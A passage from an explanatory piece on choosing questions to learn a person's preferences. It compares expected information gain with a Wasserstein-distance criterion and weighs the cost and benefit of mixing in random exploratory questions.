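Wu and colleagues also compared EIG with the Wasserstein distance on a simulated preference question with 81 possible settings. Only two settings scored within 20% of the best under EIG, against 11 under Wasserstein. When the search tried only every eighth setting, the average loss was 23% of the range of scores for EIG and 5% for Wasserstein. But they judged each criterion by its own score, and a coarse search loses less on a flatter score whether or not that criterion picks better questions. They did not give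 the system a wrong model in this test, and they chose only one question at a time.

The Wasserstein score has the drawback of depending on the units of θ, which EIG does not. Using it to choose questions also doesn't change how the assistant updates its beliefs, so the assistant would still be 98.5% sure after three answers of "beach".

### Mixing in random questions

Sloman and colleagues also suggest adding some exploratory questions, which protect against errors that nobody thought to model. In the example of length and formality, random pairs would have shown that length doesn't matter.

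Asking some questions at random slows learning when the model is right. In the simulation by Park and Collins, a random query was worth about 0.6 of one chosen by EIG. If that ratio held throughout, making one question in five random would reduce progress by about 8%.

Random questions also test the model better than questions chosen by EIG. EIG favours questions where the model gives each answer a probability near 50%, so neither answer would be surprising. On random pairs, the model often makes confident predictions, which the person's answers can contradict.
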